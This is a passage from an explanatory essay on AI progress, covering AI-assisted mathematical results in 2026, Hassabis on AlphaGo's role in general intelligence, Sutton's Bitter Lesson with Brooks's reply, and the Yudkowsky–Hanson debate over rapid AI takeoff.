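Easy verification also isn't enough by itself to make a general-purpose model good at a task. A program can score a game of chess perfectly, but even the best general-purpose models are far weaker than dedicated engines, and a hobbyist leaderboard rates GPT-5.5 about level with a random mover. In *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Dubach reports Karpathy's explanation that models become good at whatever their developers put into the training, with the improvement at chess between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as an example. Developers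 have had much stronger commercial reasons to train models to write code than to play chess.

Results from 2026 fit the prediction that mathematics would advance quickly. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in a plane. By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify but very unlikely to be found by brute force. In November, AI was used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

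These results don't isolate the effect of verification, because models also had a great deal of mathematical writing to learn from. They also concern problems that people had already posed. In their conversation, published months before the Riemann proof, Hassabis told Manyika that the harder test of creativity is to come up with a conjecture as meaningful as Riemann's. No program can quickly check whether a new question is worth asking.

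### AlphaGo as part of the path

In March 2026, Hassabis argued that general intelligence will require combining Gemini's models of the world, AlphaGo's search and planning, and specialised tools such as AlphaFold. He wrote that the latest Gemini models already use some techniques from AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and that a version of Gemini reached gold-medal level at the 2025 Olympiad with "an approach inspired by AlphaGo".

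Hassabis has a stake in this account because he runs the company that built AlphaGo and now sells Gemini. He did not name the techniques, so outsiders can't judge how much they contribute. AlphaProof is good evidence that AlphaGo's methods can be useful in a broader system, but it doesn't show that they are necessary. DeepSeek's model reached a high level in mathematics without tree search.

In his conversation with Manyika, he gives AlphaGo a smaller role. He expects foundation models, the large models that learn from broad data, to be the backbone of any future general system. He thinks making them larger may not be enough, and that a few more breakthroughs as important as transformers or deep reinforcement learning could still be necessary.

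### The Bitter Lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, reinforcement learning pioneer Rich Sutton drew a different conclusion from the same history. He argued that researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge of a subject into AI systems, which helps at first, but that general methods that can use more computing power, above all search and learning, eventually do much better. Reed and colleagues cite the essay as a reason to build one general network such as Gato.

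Several of the narrow systems fit this pattern. Shannon preferred chess programs that examined only promising moves, but programs that searched almost every move won out. At Bell Labs, learned filters replaced hand-made templates, and AlphaGo Zero did better without training on human games. On this view, the general method carries over from one task to the next, rather than the specialist knowledge.

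The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied that human ingenuity had moved into the design of the networks. Convolution, for example, builds in the knowledge that an object looks much the same wherever it appears in a picture. The Bell Labs results support Brooks, because the convolutional network clearly beat an ordinary one with slightly more parameters. AlphaFold 2 is an even better example, since it learned from a small collection of structures and relied on extensive built-in knowledge about proteins.

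Sutton's claim is about the long run, however, and built-in knowledge does seem to matter less as data and computing power grow. Transformers have largely replaced convolutional networks in image encoders, and in 2024 AlphaFold 3 dropped some of its predecessor's special treatment of geometry. Built-in knowledge is therefore most valuable when data is scarce, as it still is in much of science and robotics.

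Language models fit the lesson only partly. They improve with more computing power, but they depend on an enormous amount of knowledge that people have written down. Sutton has criticised them for this dependence and favours systems that learn from their own experience.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero also revived an argument about how quickly general intelligence might arrive. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, and the economist Robin Hanson debated whether a single AI system could rapidly overtake the rest of the world, which they called "foom". Yudkowsky thought it could, because a better basic design might bring large gains across many subjects. Hanson expected progress to come from many firms gradually accumulating specialised tools and knowledge.

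In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) counted the program as evidence for his side of the debate. A single laboratory had used a fairly simple design and, after three days of training, surpassed centuries of human knowledge about Go without using it. He accepted that AlphaGo was not a general AI, but argued that if progress depended on many specialised parts from many companies, one laboratory should not have been able to master Go this way.

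Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple, powerful tool, like the methods that let computers sort lists faster than people. Most useful software combines many such tools in complicated ways, so finding another one showed little about general intelligence. He had written on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that big jumps in innovation are rare and that most value comes from many small ones. He estimated that, at past rates of progress, human-level AI might take centuries.

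Hanson's reply was reasonable as a judgement about AlphaGo Zero alone. Go has fixed rules, unlimited practice and a clear winner, so success there would not have been very surprising even if the method worked nowhere else. Later language models are much stronger evidence against his broader forecast than AlphaGo Zero, because they cover so many subjects. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, later commented on Yudkowsky's post that much of it also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3, in which a simple transformer and a lot of computing power beat many specialised programs.

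Other developments favour Hanson's view. Language models became broad by absorbing human knowledge, which AlphaGo Zero had discarded. No laboratory has a large lead, and in late 2026 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had similar scores on the ARC tests. Progress has been fast, but it has taken years of work and spending by many companies, including chipmakers and data centre builders.

Yudkowsky has since said that events went even further in his direction than he had argued, because systems with surprisingly simple designs were able to generalise. But he added that this also made it more plausible that AI would progress more slowly, reaching roughly human ability through scale alone and staying there for a while before becoming superintelligent.
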